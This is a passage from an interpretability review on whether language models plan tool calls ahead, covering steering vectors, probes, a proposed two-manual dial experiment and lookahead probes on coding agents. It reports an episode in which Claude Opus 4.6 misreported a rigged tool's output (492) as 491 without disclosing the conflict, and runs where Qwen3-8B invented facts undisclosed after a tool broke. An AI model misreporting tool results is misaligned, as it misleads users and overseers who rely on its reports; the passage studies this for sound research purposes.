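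The vector also worked outside coding. After adjusting its length, Gong and colleagues used it to control calls for web searches, database queries and emails, and it succeeded in all 300 pairs. They then applied the original vector to long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 available tools. It induced calls on 70.0% of turns where the model would have answered in text and suppressed 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. Random vectors of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

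The evidence suggests that the prompt creates a strong tendency to call a tool and that "discuss" switches it off, rather than "write" switching it on. With neutral wording, the probability of a call was 0.85, compared with 0.004 for "discuss" and similar verbs. Most of this tendency came from the instructions on how to format a call. Removing them reduced the probability almost to zero, while keeping only those instructions and the request raised it almost to 1 for both kinds of wording.

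Gong and colleagues used transcoders to locate the suppression. Between layers 20 and 23, features more active on "discuss" prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference as features more active on "write" prompts. Many of the "discuss" features seemed to represent analysis or the lack of need for a tool. Zeroing five of them made the model call its tool on 25.5% of "discuss" prompts. In later layers, three attention heads shift their attention towards the formatting instructions on "write" prompts and help produce the opening marker. Suppression made the larger contribution in all seven models tested, which came from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families.

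This mechanism has little in common with the ones that plan text. In a couplet, the model has to retrieve a sound or a word and prepare a line for it, whereas here a verb changes the strength of a default and the marker is the next token. The wording also matters when the task and the tool stay the same. The tool would presumably return much the same result for either verb, so a difference in the expected result probably doesn't explain the decision. The decision might still depend on an estimate of whether the result is needed, which would fit the labels on some of the suppressing features.

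### Whether a tool is needed

A probe can also predict what the situation requires, which may differ from what the model is about to do. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on sparse autoencoder features from GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B, using recorded multi-step tasks. At each step, the probe predicted whether the dataset's correct next action was a tool call. It was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. They preferred features because a person can inspect them, although probes on the raw hidden states did better. The most predictive features came mainly from late layers, and their labels included numbers, measurements and formal language.

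Their figures suggest that the probe doesn't track the model's own decision. On steps that needed a tool, the GPT-OSS probe correctly predicted a call 74% of the time. On held-out tasks, the model failed to make about a third of the necessary calls, and the probe had predicted a call in about 75% of these cases. If the probe tracked the model's intention, it should have predicted a call less often before an omission than it did overall.

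Tatsat and Shater's ablation test doesn't resolve this, because it removed features from the probe's input and didn't intervene on the running model. Zeroing the ten most important features changed the GPT-OSS probe's answer on four of ten steps, while zeroing 200 features changed the Gemma probe's answer on only one of ten. These results show how much the probes depend on those features, but not whether the features affect the models' behaviour.

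### Turning these experiments into tests of reuse

The steering experiments on tool calls show that a model's state can influence an action before the action appears in the text. The action is itself text the model writes, either a tool's name or the marker that opens a call. None of the experiments varied what the tool would return while keeping the request fixed, so they can't show that a model chose a call based on a prediction of its result. They also didn't test components known to plan text, but each could become a test of reuse with further measurements.

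For tool vectors, the main change would be to put more text between the steered state and the tool's name. Some formats, such as the one in the Llama 3 weather example, put the arguments before the name. A researcher could steer Gemma-3-27B towards another tool at the end of the user's request and see whether the arguments change to suit it. The tool's name would then correspond to the last word of a couplet, and the arguments to the line leading up to it. To check that the arguments point to the new tool, the researcher could give them to an unsteered copy of the model, without the request, and ask it to complete the name. If it named the new tool, the next step would be to disable the five rhyme heads. If tool calls reuse the rhyme-planning mechanism, the arguments should no longer adapt to steering, while calls without steering should remain well formed.

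The study of reasoning models needs a briefer intervention. A researcher could steer only at the last prompt token, let the model reason without further steering, and see whether the decision still flips. The invented justifications would then be more interesting, because a chain of thought that prepares for a call might be a form of backward planning. Maar and colleagues' fragment test would also apply, with an unsteered copy of the model continuing from the second half of the reasoning. If the copy made the call more often than chance, the early state would have shaped text that leads to the call. In Qwen3-14B, the researcher could also disable the intermediate features that link "accountant" to "an" and check whether the reasoning still leads to the call.

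The tool-call vector is easier to compare with text planning, because Hanna and Ameisen also studied Qwen3-8B. A researcher could disable the suppressing features and the three late heads while the model chooses between "a" and "an", then disable the features that mediate the article choice while the model chooses whether to call a tool. If both interventions impaired the choice being tested more than disabling equally active random components did, that would suggest a shared mechanism. Separate mechanisms seem more likely, because the three heads are so specific to formatting instructions.

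The tool-need probes would require the most work. The researcher would first have to retrain them on what the model does, then remove the selected features while the model runs to see whether its tool calls change. Only features whose removal changes the calls would be worth looking for when the model writes couplets or chooses articles, and finding them there would show at most that the tasks share a representation.

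## Testing whether the expected result shapes the call

Suppose a model calls a tool to run a short program and expects it to print 491. The model may never use this expectation. It may compare the expectation with the output and detect a mismatch if the tool prints 492. Or it may have written this particular program because it expected the program to print 491. Backward planning over an outcome requires this last case, the only one in which the expected result shapes the call.

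### A tool result that was off by one

The best-documented internal expectation of this kind comes from Claude Opus 4.6. In automated tests before its release in February 2026, the model sometimes misreported a tool's output when the output was wrong or surprising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues both analyse one such episode. The user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code execution tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to its system prompt, users couldn't see tool outputs for security reasons, but the model should report results accurately.

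Anthropic's first analysis found that features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers checked whether Opus 4.6 meant to deceive. An attribution graph suggested a more benign explanation. The model had worked out the answer before it called the tool, while reading the question, where features for "ends with 91" were active. When it wrote its reply, it attended to both this earlier answer and the tool result, where an "ends in 92" feature was active, but the earlier answer had more influence.

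Descriptions from the natural language autoencoder, which turns a hidden state into text, also mentioned deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where the model misreported the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The system card places the deception features on the tokens after "491". The model computes the state at a token after choosing that token, so in both accounts the signs of deception appeared only after it had chosen the number.

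Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a copy of the model fine-tuned to describe hidden states in words. On the token after "491", it wrote that the assistant was "about to complete a deceptive response". This adds little to the autoencoder's reading because the two methods are so similar. In another check, Anthropic had Opus 4.6 continue the transcript as the user, and it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" The model can evidently detect the mismatch in a finished transcript, but this doesn't show that it had done so while answering.

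### What the episode supports

The episode supports the claim that a model can represent a tool's expected result before the call. However, 491 was both the answer to the user's question and what a working tool would have returned, so the "ends with 91" features may have represented only the answer. A researcher could separate the two by telling the model that the tool always adds one to its output. If the model represents the expected result, it should then represent 492 as well as 491 before the call.

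The evidence of surprise is weaker. The deception readings suggest that Opus 4.6 noticed a conflict between its own report and the tool's output, but they don't show that it noticed anything when 492 arrived. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports neurons whose activity follows prediction errors while a model solves mathematical problems, dropping at the step where a confident model goes wrong. A researcher could test for surprise by checking whether such neurons respond differently when the tool returns 492 than when it returns 491. So far, the evidence for these neurons is correlational and comes from written reasoning.

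The episode provides no evidence that the expected result shaped the call. The user had supplied the problem and asked for the tool, so the model had every reason to make the same call whatever number it expected. In the graph, the stored answer affected only the later text that repeated it, which is what the stored-answer explanation predicts. *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) gives a general definition of such conflicts: with $f(q)$ for the model's own answer to a question and $f(q;\mathcal{T})$ for its answer with a set of tools $\mathcal{T}$, there is a conflict when

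$$f(q) \neq f(q;\mathcal{T}).$$

Both terms are answers. Experiments built on this definition can reveal which source the model trusts, but not why it made the call.

### How far to trust the written descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the tool episode to explain how they handle details that natural language autoencoders invent. They read the descriptions for themes and put more weight on specific claims that recur over several tokens. When they tested the method on ordinary text, recurring claims were more likely to be true. The deception reading is weak on its own by this rule, because it appeared only at the misreported answer, but the separate feature analysis supports it. The test covered only claims about the text, which a reader can check. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) warns that claims about the model's own reasoning could be wrong in the same way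 and are harder to verify.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee accurate descriptions either. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B whose training began with entirely implausible statements. It reconstructed hidden states almost as well as one that began with plausible statements, although 99.3% of the statements it produced were implausible.

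The descriptions seem to reveal some cases where a model internally represents a tool's result as made up. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that were impossible because a necessary tool was broken. They kept the runs in which the model invented a fact or status without disclosing it, and looked for signs of invention in descriptions of the invented passage. Some descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records", and such signs were about equally likely anywhere in the passage. Bazzani and Mossing did not use the scores to compare autoencoders because they varied too much between training runs. Like the Opus 4.6 readings, these descriptions concern text the model wrote after the tool had failed.

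Current tools for reading hidden states are poor at showing what a model would have done under other conditions, including whether it would have made a different call if it had expected a different result. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.8 predicted whether a specific edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. It did no better when it could query the other model's activations with interpretability tools than when it saw only the transcript.

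### Noticing a result without acting on it

Behavioural evidence suggests that agents often fail to use a surprising result when choosing their next call. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three agent benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but used it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, they read documentation of a command that returned the full solution in over 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. The agents may have failed to notice the solutions, or they may have noticed them and thought it wrong to use them. Their behaviour alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

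Studies of hidden states also show that information inside a model does not always affect what the model does. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found signals in hidden states that predict reasoning errors, but four kinds of intervention failed to use those signals to improve reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), probes could recover the state of the environment from an agent's activations, yet corrections to the agent's beliefs rarely coincided with changes in its action. Replacing part of the written reasoning had a strong effect on which action the agent preferred. So finding an expected result in the hidden state before a call would not be enough to show that it shapes the call. Even a model trained to predict tool responses, such as *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), is given the call and predicts what follows.

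*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports the nearest existing intervention. GPT-OSS-20B chose actions in pairs of situations where moving the agent or its goal changed the best action. Copying the hidden state from one situation to the other at a single layer never changed the action in 456 runs, but copying it at all layers always did. When both situations called for the same action, copying left the action unchanged in all 144 runs. The copied states therefore control the action, but they could have contained the action itself, so an experiment on expected results has to vary the result and the call independently.

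### A dial with two manuals

The following experiment, which is a proposal, would do this. A tool `set_dial(n)` heats a water bath and returns its temperature $T$ in degrees. The prompt contains one of two manuals, which describe different dials:

$$\text{A: } T = 10 + 2n, \qquad \text{B: } T = 30 - 2n.$$

The user asks for as many degrees as there are hours in a day, or as many as there are ounces in a pound. The numbers 24 and 16 therefore never appear in the request. The correct calls are:

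| Goal | Manual A | Manual B |
|---|---|---|
| 24 degrees | `set_dial(7)` | `set_dial(3)` |
| 16 degrees | `set_dial(3)` | `set_dial(7)` |

Each goal leads to each call equally often, so knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The model has to write the call immediately, because otherwise it could write "24" in its reasoning and read it back. Before intervening, the researcher should confirm that the model makes all four calls correctly.

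The main test copies the hidden state from the prompt with goal 24 and manual A into the prompt with goal 16 and manual B. Without intervention, both prompts lead to a 7. If the copied state carries the intended result, the call will change to 3, which is the call manual B gives for 24 degrees. If the state carries only the call, the call will stay at 7. Neither prompt produces a 3 on its own, so a 3 can't have been copied from the first run.

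A probe could not replace this test because, with only two goals and two manuals, the manual and the call together determine the goal. A flexible probe might therefore output 24 from a state that encoded only manual A and a 7. Sion met a similar problem in a follow-up experiment, where identifying the option the model had chosen could be enough to determine the unchosen one that the probe was supposed to find.

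### A third manual

Two results of the main test would still be ambiguous. If the call stays at 7, the patch might have carried the call or done nothing. If the call changes to 3, the patch might have carried manual A and not the goal, because 16 degrees under manual A also requires a 3.

A third manual resolves both. The researcher should choose the layers and positions to patch using manuals A and B only, then test them on manual C, $T = 40 - 4n$. Under C, 16 degrees requires a 6 and 24 degrees requires a 4. The possible explanations now predict different calls:

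| Copied from | Copied into | No effect | Carries the result | Carries the manual | Carries the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 under A | 16 under B | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 24 under A | 16 under C | 6 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 24 under B | 16 under C | 6 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 16 under A | 16 under C | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The second and third rows matter most. If the call changes to 4 in both, the patch has the same effect whether the first prompt led to a 7 or a 3. In the last row, both prompts have the same intended result, so a patch that carries only the result should not change the call.

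A patch of the whole hidden state may carry the goal and the manual together, which would produce the first prompt's call. The four original prompts offer a way to isolate the goal. If $h_{24,A}$ is the average state for goal 24 under manual A, and so on, the researcher can compute

$$v_{\text{result}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(h_{24,A} + h_{24,B}) - (h_{16,A} + h_{16,B})\right].$$

Each inner bracket contains one prompt with each manual and one prompt that leads to each call, so whatever the state encodes about the manual alone or the call alone should roughly cancel out. Adding this vector to the state for 16 degrees under manual C should change the call from 6 to 4.

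The vector might still represent the words "hours in a day" and not the number 24. The researcher can reduce this risk by averaging over several ways of giving each goal, such as the number of letters in the Greek alphabet for 24 and the number of pawns in a chess set for 16. *Copied, Mixed or Computed* (Merin, 2026) shows why this precaution is necessary. In the four models tested, every input token that Merin varied, including an irrelevant colour word, left a trace in the state at the end of the prompt. On two-step arithmetic problems, an intervention meant to change a computed value changed the answer in 28% to 35% of cases, but in only 1% to 3% after Merin removed the part of the intervention that came from a copied digit.

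### Random patches and the choice of position

Any large disturbance might change a digit, so the experiment also needs control patches that carry no relevant information. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) used two such controls that would suit the dial. One adds a random change of the same size as the real patch, and the other replaces a state with itself, which should have no effect. The random patches should rarely change a 6 into a 4. They should also produce 3, 4 and 7 about equally often, or the researcher will have to correct for the model's bias toward some digits.

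*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many intervention methods push models into states outside their normal range, which can activate otherwise inactive circuits of the kind Lin and Liu warned about. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how common one version of this problem is in practice. It helps to measure how far the patched state lies from normal ones and to patch a neighbouring token for comparison. In Gemma 3, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that patching one token recovered 24.3% of an effect on the model's stated confidence, while patching the next token recovered none. Before patching, the states at both positions were equally close to the states they were meant to restore, so general disruption can't explain the difference.

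As in a couplet, a newline is a better place to patch than the words that give the goal. It is also better than the token just before the digit, where the state may already contain the digit. Suppose the prompt gives the goal, then a newline, then the manual. The state at the newline can contain the goal but not the manual or the correct call, because the manual comes later. If patching there changes a 6 to a 4 under manual C, the model must have stored something about the goal at the newline and later used it to choose the call.

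A failure would be harder to interpret. *Where's the Plan?* found that most models looked back at the rhyme word instead of relying on the newline, and a model could look back at "hours in a day" in the same way. The researcher should therefore also try patching tokens after the manual. They should also patch several layers together, because single-layer results with GPT-OSS-20B were uniformly negative. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, patching the states of earlier tokens from layer 23 onward can't have any effect, because later computation doesn't read them.

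Merin's results suggest that a model without written reasoning might not start computing the answer until the last moment. On two-step problems that the model answered directly, Merin replaced the whole state at all five positions between the first equation and the token before the answer. This produced the answer expected if the model carried an intermediate value in only 0.2% to 0.3% of cases, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the state at one of the original numbers. But the method can detect an unwritten value when a model uses one. Qwen2.5-7B can name the capital of the country that contains a given city without writing the country's name. Changing its representation of the country at the position where the model used it changed the answer. At the last token, a probe could still read the country, but even replacing the whole state had no effect. This recall task would make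 a good positive control for the dial experiment.

### Intended and predicted results

The dial experiment tests whether a result that the user wants shapes the call. In the server-log example, the model instead avoided a command because it predicted an unwanted result. A small change to the dial request would test this kind of prediction. The user could tell the model to set the dial to 7, or to 5 if a 7 would heat the bath above 20 degrees. The request then doesn't specify the result of a 7, even indirectly, so the model has to work it out from the manual. Under manual A, a 7 would give 24 degrees, so the right call is 5. Under manual B, it would give 16 degrees, so the right call is 7.

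If the user instead allows a 7 unless it would leave the bath below 20 degrees, the correct calls swap. The predicted result and the call are again independent, so the researcher can use the same kind of vector, averaged over both versions of the request. But the manual now determines the predicted result, so the vector can't separate the predicted result from the manual without more manuals and different dial settings. This version would be harder to run, but a success would be better evidence that the model anticipates what a tool will do.

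### Whether this is only arithmetic

Solving $10 + 2n = 24$ is ordinary arithmetic with 24 as an intermediate value, and language models are known to represent such values. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) converted the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B into token scores at each layer as it processed 4,401 arithmetic prompts. The intermediate result was the highest-scoring token at some layer for 63.6% of the prompts. A positive result with the dial might therefore show only that the model can rearrange a formula.

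But a rhyme word is an intermediate value too. In the carrot couplet, "rabbit" comes between reading "grab it" and writing "His hunger was like a starving". Hanna and Ameisen's conditions concern what a representation of the target causes, whatever the target is and however the model works it out. If a representation of 24 causes a call that makes the tool return 24, it meets those conditions as well as "rabbit" does. The arithmetic objection is stronger against the claim that the model is doing something specific to tools. To test that claim, the researcher could present the same equation as a plain mathematics problem and add $v_{\text{result}}$ there. If the answer changed in the same way, the model would probably be applying a general method for solving equations to the dial.

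The dial task also requires very little lookahead, because the model can work out the call from the goal with a single formula. A longer version would limit the dial to settings up to 5 and add a second tool, `choose_mode`, which lets the model choose whether formula A or formula B applies. The model can then reach 24 degrees only in mode B and 16 degrees only in mode A, with the dial at 3 in both cases. It has to choose the mode to get a result that arrives only after the next call. If the dial instead runs from 5 to 9, the correct mode for each goal switches, so the goal and the first call again vary independently.

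In this version, the researcher would add the goal vector, averaged over both dial ranges, before the model chooses the mode. A model that plans ahead should switch modes and then set the dial correctly for the new goal. A model that considers only the immediate call would have no basis for choosing between the modes. The formulas should change from prompt to prompt so the model can't learn which mode goes with which goal.

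## Testing whether a program's behaviour is represented before it runs

A model may represent the behaviour of a program it is reading, such as the value the program returns or the tests it passes, or it may represent the behaviour of code it hasn't written yet. Only the second could involve planning, because a finished program can no longer change to suit a target. Experiments on both have mostly used probes.

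### A small model trained on robot programs

Jin and Rinard (2024) ran an early test in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs for Karel, a robot on an 8-by-8 grid. The programs used only five commands, which move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up a marker. Each training example showed five starting grids and the grids the program produced from them, followed by the program. The text never included the grids in between. After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

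Jin and Rinard then ran the model's programs one command at a time. They trained probes to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle from the model's hidden state, averaged over all layers. The table gives the probes' combined accuracy on these three properties, in percent, for the robot's current state and for its state after commands the model had not yet written.

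| Predictor | Now | One command later | Two commands later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 63.2 | 61.1 | 60.1 |
| One-layer neural network | 79.1 | 75.1 | 72.5 |
| Two-layer neural network | 82.3 | 79.2 | 77.3 |
| Baseline: the true current state stays the same | 100 | 83.9 | 75.6 |

Only the two-layer probe beat the baseline, and only at two commands ahead. However, the comparison favours the baseline, which starts from the true current state, while the probes have to decode that state from the model. A probe that decoded the current state with 82.3% accuracy and predicted no change would probably score well below 77.3%, so the hidden states seem to contain some information about what comes next. But the prompt includes the output grids, and near the end of a program the robot is about to reach its final position. The probe may be decoding that position, even if the model has not planned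 how the robot will get there.

A flexible probe could also have learned from its training labels what each command does and run the programs itself, even if the hidden states only listed the commands so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands meant, re-ran the same programs under the new rules and trained new probes on the original hidden states. If those states only listed commands, the new probes should have been just as accurate as the old ones. When they swapped left and right turns, the one-layer network's accuracy on the current state fell from 79.1% to 76.7%. When they reassigned all five commands, so that, for example, "turn right" moved the robot forward, it fell to 66.7%.

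Jin and Rinard concluded that the model represents what the commands really do. The larger drop is weaker evidence for this than its size suggests, because four of the five commands turn the robot under the reassigned rules, compared with two originally, which makes its direction harder to track whatever the hidden states contain. Swapping left and right keeps the task about equally hard, and accuracy on the current state still fell by 1.7 to 5.9 points, depending on the probe. But they did not alter the hidden states, so they could not tell whether the model uses this representation to choose its commands.

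### Answers that are present but not yet usable

A probe may find an answer that the model itself can't use yet. Chen, Guo and colleagues measured this gap in *From Brewing into Resolution* (2026), using 24,300 short Python programs, each with a single-digit answer. Each prompt contains a program and ends with a comment such as `# The value of result is "`, so the model has to predict the digit without running the code.

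At every layer, Chen and colleagues read the hidden state at the end of the prompt in two ways. One is a linear probe. In the other, context-stripped decoding, they copy the state into the same layer of a second prompt, which contains only the closing comment, and let the model's remaining layers finish the computation. The code is no longer there, so the digit has to come from the copied state. The comment alone already favours some digits, so they subtract the scores it produces without the copied state:

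$$z^{\ell} = z^{\ell}_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{base}}.$$

Chen and colleagues call the answer available from the first layer at which the probe is right, and ready from the first layer at which both methods are right. They call the interval between these layers "brewing". It averaged 10.7 layers in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, and ranged from 24% to 42% of the network's depth across 16 models.

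An answer can be available to a probe without being ready for the model's later layers to use. Training fits the probe to any directions in the state that correlate with the answer, while the later layers respond only to what their fixed weights pick up. An early state might also contain some of the numbers used to compute the answer, which would let a probe predict the digit before the model has computed it.

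The size of the gap depends partly on how Chen and colleagues define availability. A probe on an early layer can be right by luck, or because the digit appears in the code. In one family of programs, which only pass a value along unchanged, the probe was first right about a tenth of the way through the network. The average gap was still around 10 layers when the probe had to be right for three layers in a row. A lucky guess at a single layer is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a probe that keeps guessing a common digit would still meet this requirement.

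Interventions suggest that readiness affects the model's output. When Chen and colleagues copied states into another neutral prompt, the model produced the right digit 21.2 percentage points more often with states from the first ready layer than with states from earlier layers. In one group of programs whose answer became available but never ready, blending the earlier state back in near the end of the network corrected 22% to 38% of the wrong answers. The model also lost some correct answers after they were ready. The share of arithmetic programs where this happened rose from 25.4% with two steps to 47.5% with four.

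However, readiness is not necessary for a correct answer. When the answer never became ready, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B still gave the right digit 17.7% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The later layers can attend to the code again in the original prompt, but not during context-stripped decoding.

### The same computation as a loop and as separate lines

The gap between an answer being available and being ready helps explain why models handle equivalent programs differently. For example, one program starts with `a = 3` and `b = 4`, runs the line `a, b = b, a + 1` four times in a loop, and returns `a`, which is then 5. The unrolled version writes the line out four times. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the answer became ready and remained so through to the output in 35.5% of loop programs but only 28.0% of unrolled ones. The answer became available at similar depths in both versions, but was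 less likely to become ready in the unrolled one.

Chen and colleagues traced part of this difference to late feed-forward blocks. For 70 pairs where the model got the unrolled version wrong, they copied the outputs of the blocks in layers 25 and 26 from the loop run into the unrolled run. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the correct digit's score and corrected 13 of the 70 answers. As a control, they copied only the layer 26 block's output from an unrelated program, which closed 29.5% of the gap and corrected no answers. The fair comparison is with copying only that block's output from the loop run, which closed 59.8% of the gap and corrected one answer.

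This experiment does not test planning, because the programs were complete before the model read them, but it shows why a successful probe is weak evidence of lookahead. If a probe predicts the result of a future edit from layer 5, the model may be unable to use that information until layer 15, or at all. The information also has to form early enough in the network, because later tokens can use it only in the layers above. A researcher could test for this with context-stripped decoding, by copying the state into a prompt containing only the question of whether the next edit will pass its tests. If the remaining layers answered correctly, the prediction would at least be in a form the model can use.

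### Probes for correct code

Other researchers have trained probes to predict whether a program is correct without running it. In earlier work, the best probe directions picked the correct program from four candidates 41% to 63% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 25% for guessing. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues, 2026) compared 576 configurations of such probes in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that no configuration worked best in every setting.

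They suspected the probes were picking up irrelevant differences, such as variable names or coding style, so they built pairs of programs that differed only in the bug. On one benchmark, a direction found from these pairs separated other such pairs accurately, but it did not help rank the benchmark's ordinary candidates. This suggests the probes had not found a single, general representation of correctness.

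*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applied a probe to the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, and found that it could predict whether the program would be correct, even after controlling for the prompt's length. The probe may be detecting a representation of the coming program, but it may also be detecting the task's difficulty, which the model could represent without representing any particular program.

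### Coding agents and their future edits

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* makes the strongest claim of lookahead, for agents that edit real software. Two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, worked on 1,231 tasks from the benchmarks SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, with up to ten attempts at each. This produced 22,714 runs, or trajectories, with a median of 52 steps. Each step is a message with a tool call, followed by the result. The researchers saved the code after every edit and evaluated each version for four properties:

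- **Well-formedness:** the code parses or compiles.
- **Full correctness:** the code passes the benchmark's tests.
- **Partial correctness:** fewer tests fail than at the start of the task.
- **Regression:** a test that passed at the start now fails.

They then trained linear probes to predict each property of the current code from the model's hidden state. The table gives the AUC after the first layer and at the best of the five layers they probed.

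| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen3.6, Verified | Qwen3.6, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | 0.50, 0.57 | 0.76, 0.78 | 0.50, 0.59 | 0.73, 0.74 |
| Full correctness | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.59, 0.73 | 0.65, 0.83 | 0.66, 0.83 |
| Partial correctness | 0.62, 0.71 | 0.66, 0.72 | 0.65, 0.81 | 0.74, 0.84 |
| Regression | 0.55, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.75 | 0.53, 0.72 | 0.71, 0.79 |

The first-layer figures are a rough text baseline, because by then the model has done little more than gather words from its context. On Pro, the first layer predicts well-formedness almost as well as the best layer. Pro's tasks use several programming languages, so the probe may mostly be recognising the language. For full correctness, however, deeper layers add 0.14 to 0.18 in all four cases. Full-correctness probes trained on one benchmark also predicted correctness on the other, with a best AUC between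 about 0.65 and 0.78. The models therefore seem to compute something related to correctness beyond the text's surface features.

To test for lookahead, the researchers trained a separate probe for each distance $k$. Given the hidden state $h_s$ at step $s$, it predicts the property $y$ of the code $k$ steps later:

$$P(y_{s+k}=1 \mid h_s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_k^\top h_s + b_k)}}.$$

For Laguna, the AUC for full correctness fell roughly as follows:

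| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Plateau, up to 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The curve drops steeply over the first 25 steps and then flattens. Qwen3.6's curve has the same shape. The researchers call this lookahead range the agent's "latent programming horizon" and put it at about 25 steps. They excluded the last 50 steps of each run so that every distance was tested on the same hidden states. Runs could last at most 100 steps, so the lookahead results come only from the first 50 steps of the longest runs, and from fewer in shorter runs.

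The paper warns that being able to decode information from a model does not show that the information affects what the model does. Agents' behaviour also gives some reason to doubt that they act on it. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build software in stages, found that agents did not notice earlier errors in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. An agent that represented its errors and acted on them should do better, although the benchmark may have tested different models from the horizon experiment.

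### Labels that carry over from one edit to the next

A simpler possible explanation for the horizon result is that the probe reads the current state of the code. The researchers computed each label when the agent edited the code and kept it until the next edit. The median run had only two edits, and 38% of runs had fewer than two, so the label $k$ steps ahead may often be the same as the current one.

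A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If a run has $S$ steps and $m$ edits placed at random, the chance that no edit falls within a given stretch of $k$ steps is about

$$\left(1-\frac{k}{S}\right)^m.$$

Laguna's median run on Verified had 55 steps and two edits. If those edits fall at random, there is a 67% chance of no edit in the next 10 steps and a 30% chance of none in the next 25. The gaps would be longer if edits cluster, and shorter if the runs in the lookahead test had more edits than the median. Either way, a probe that detects only whether the current code is correct should predict better than chance some steps ahead, and its AUC should fall as $k$ grows, much like the published curve.

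Jin and Rinard included a baseline for this problem, and it nearly matched or beat all their probes. The horizon experiment has no such baseline. Its control shuffled the labels, which removes every real association, including the one between the current label and a later one.

The probe could also use the number of steps so far. Partial correctness and regression are both 0 by definition before the first edit, because they compare the code with its starting version. Full correctness should usually be 0 too, since a task normally begins with failing tests. If the state encodes that the agent is at step 3, the probe can therefore predict that labels soon afterwards are likely to be low, because the agent is less likely to have edited anything than at step 40.

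### Easy tasks, hard tasks and particular runs

Task difficulty could explain why the curve flattens above chance. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate reaches an AUC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, without using any information about individual runs. Within either task, its AUC is 0.50, which is chance.

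The overall AUC is a weighted average,

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = wA_{\text{within}} + (1-w)A_{\text{between}},$$

where $w$ is the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same task and the same agent. In Laguna's runs on Verified this share was only about 0.07%, so the overall AUC says almost nothing about whether a probe can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues reanalysed the collection of Verified runs that the horizon experiment used. They trained probes on the hidden states after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns to predict whether the run would eventually succeed. Within a task, the probes were near chance, with an average AUC of 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen3.6. For Laguna, the data ruled out an average AUC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal. With all tasks pooled, a baseline using three measures of how long the run had lasted beat the best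 Laguna probe, but it was also near chance within a task. The hidden states encoded run length with an $R^2$ of up to 0.98.

The reanalysis shows that the data contain strong signals of task difficulty and length, but little early sign of how a particular attempt will end. It does not refute the horizon claim, because it covered only early turns and the final outcome, whereas the original probes predicted properties at intermediate steps. For Laguna, it also left out runs longer than 16,000 tokens, while the lookahead test left out runs shorter than 50 steps, so the two may have few runs in common.

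Difficulty is also easy to predict from outside the model. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted the success of many coding agents on new tasks without observing a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.786 for a version that used only the problem statement. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, found the same confound in mathematical reasoning. A reconstructed probe scored 0.849 after four tokens across problems, but 0.496 across attempts at the same problem.

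*Doomed from the Start* (2026) used probes on hidden states to stop failing agents early, and found them consistently better than monitors that saw only the agent's behaviour. Run length and similar features are therefore unlikely to account for everything the probes detect. Task difficulty might still explain their advantage, because hidden states could encode it better than a few measures of behaviour do.

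### Controls for the horizon claim

The published trajectories would allow a much stricter test. Using only positions where the label later changes would exclude carried-over labels, but this can fail if the researcher trains a new probe on those positions. Because the label has only two values, the new probe could predict the later one by reading the current label and reversing it.

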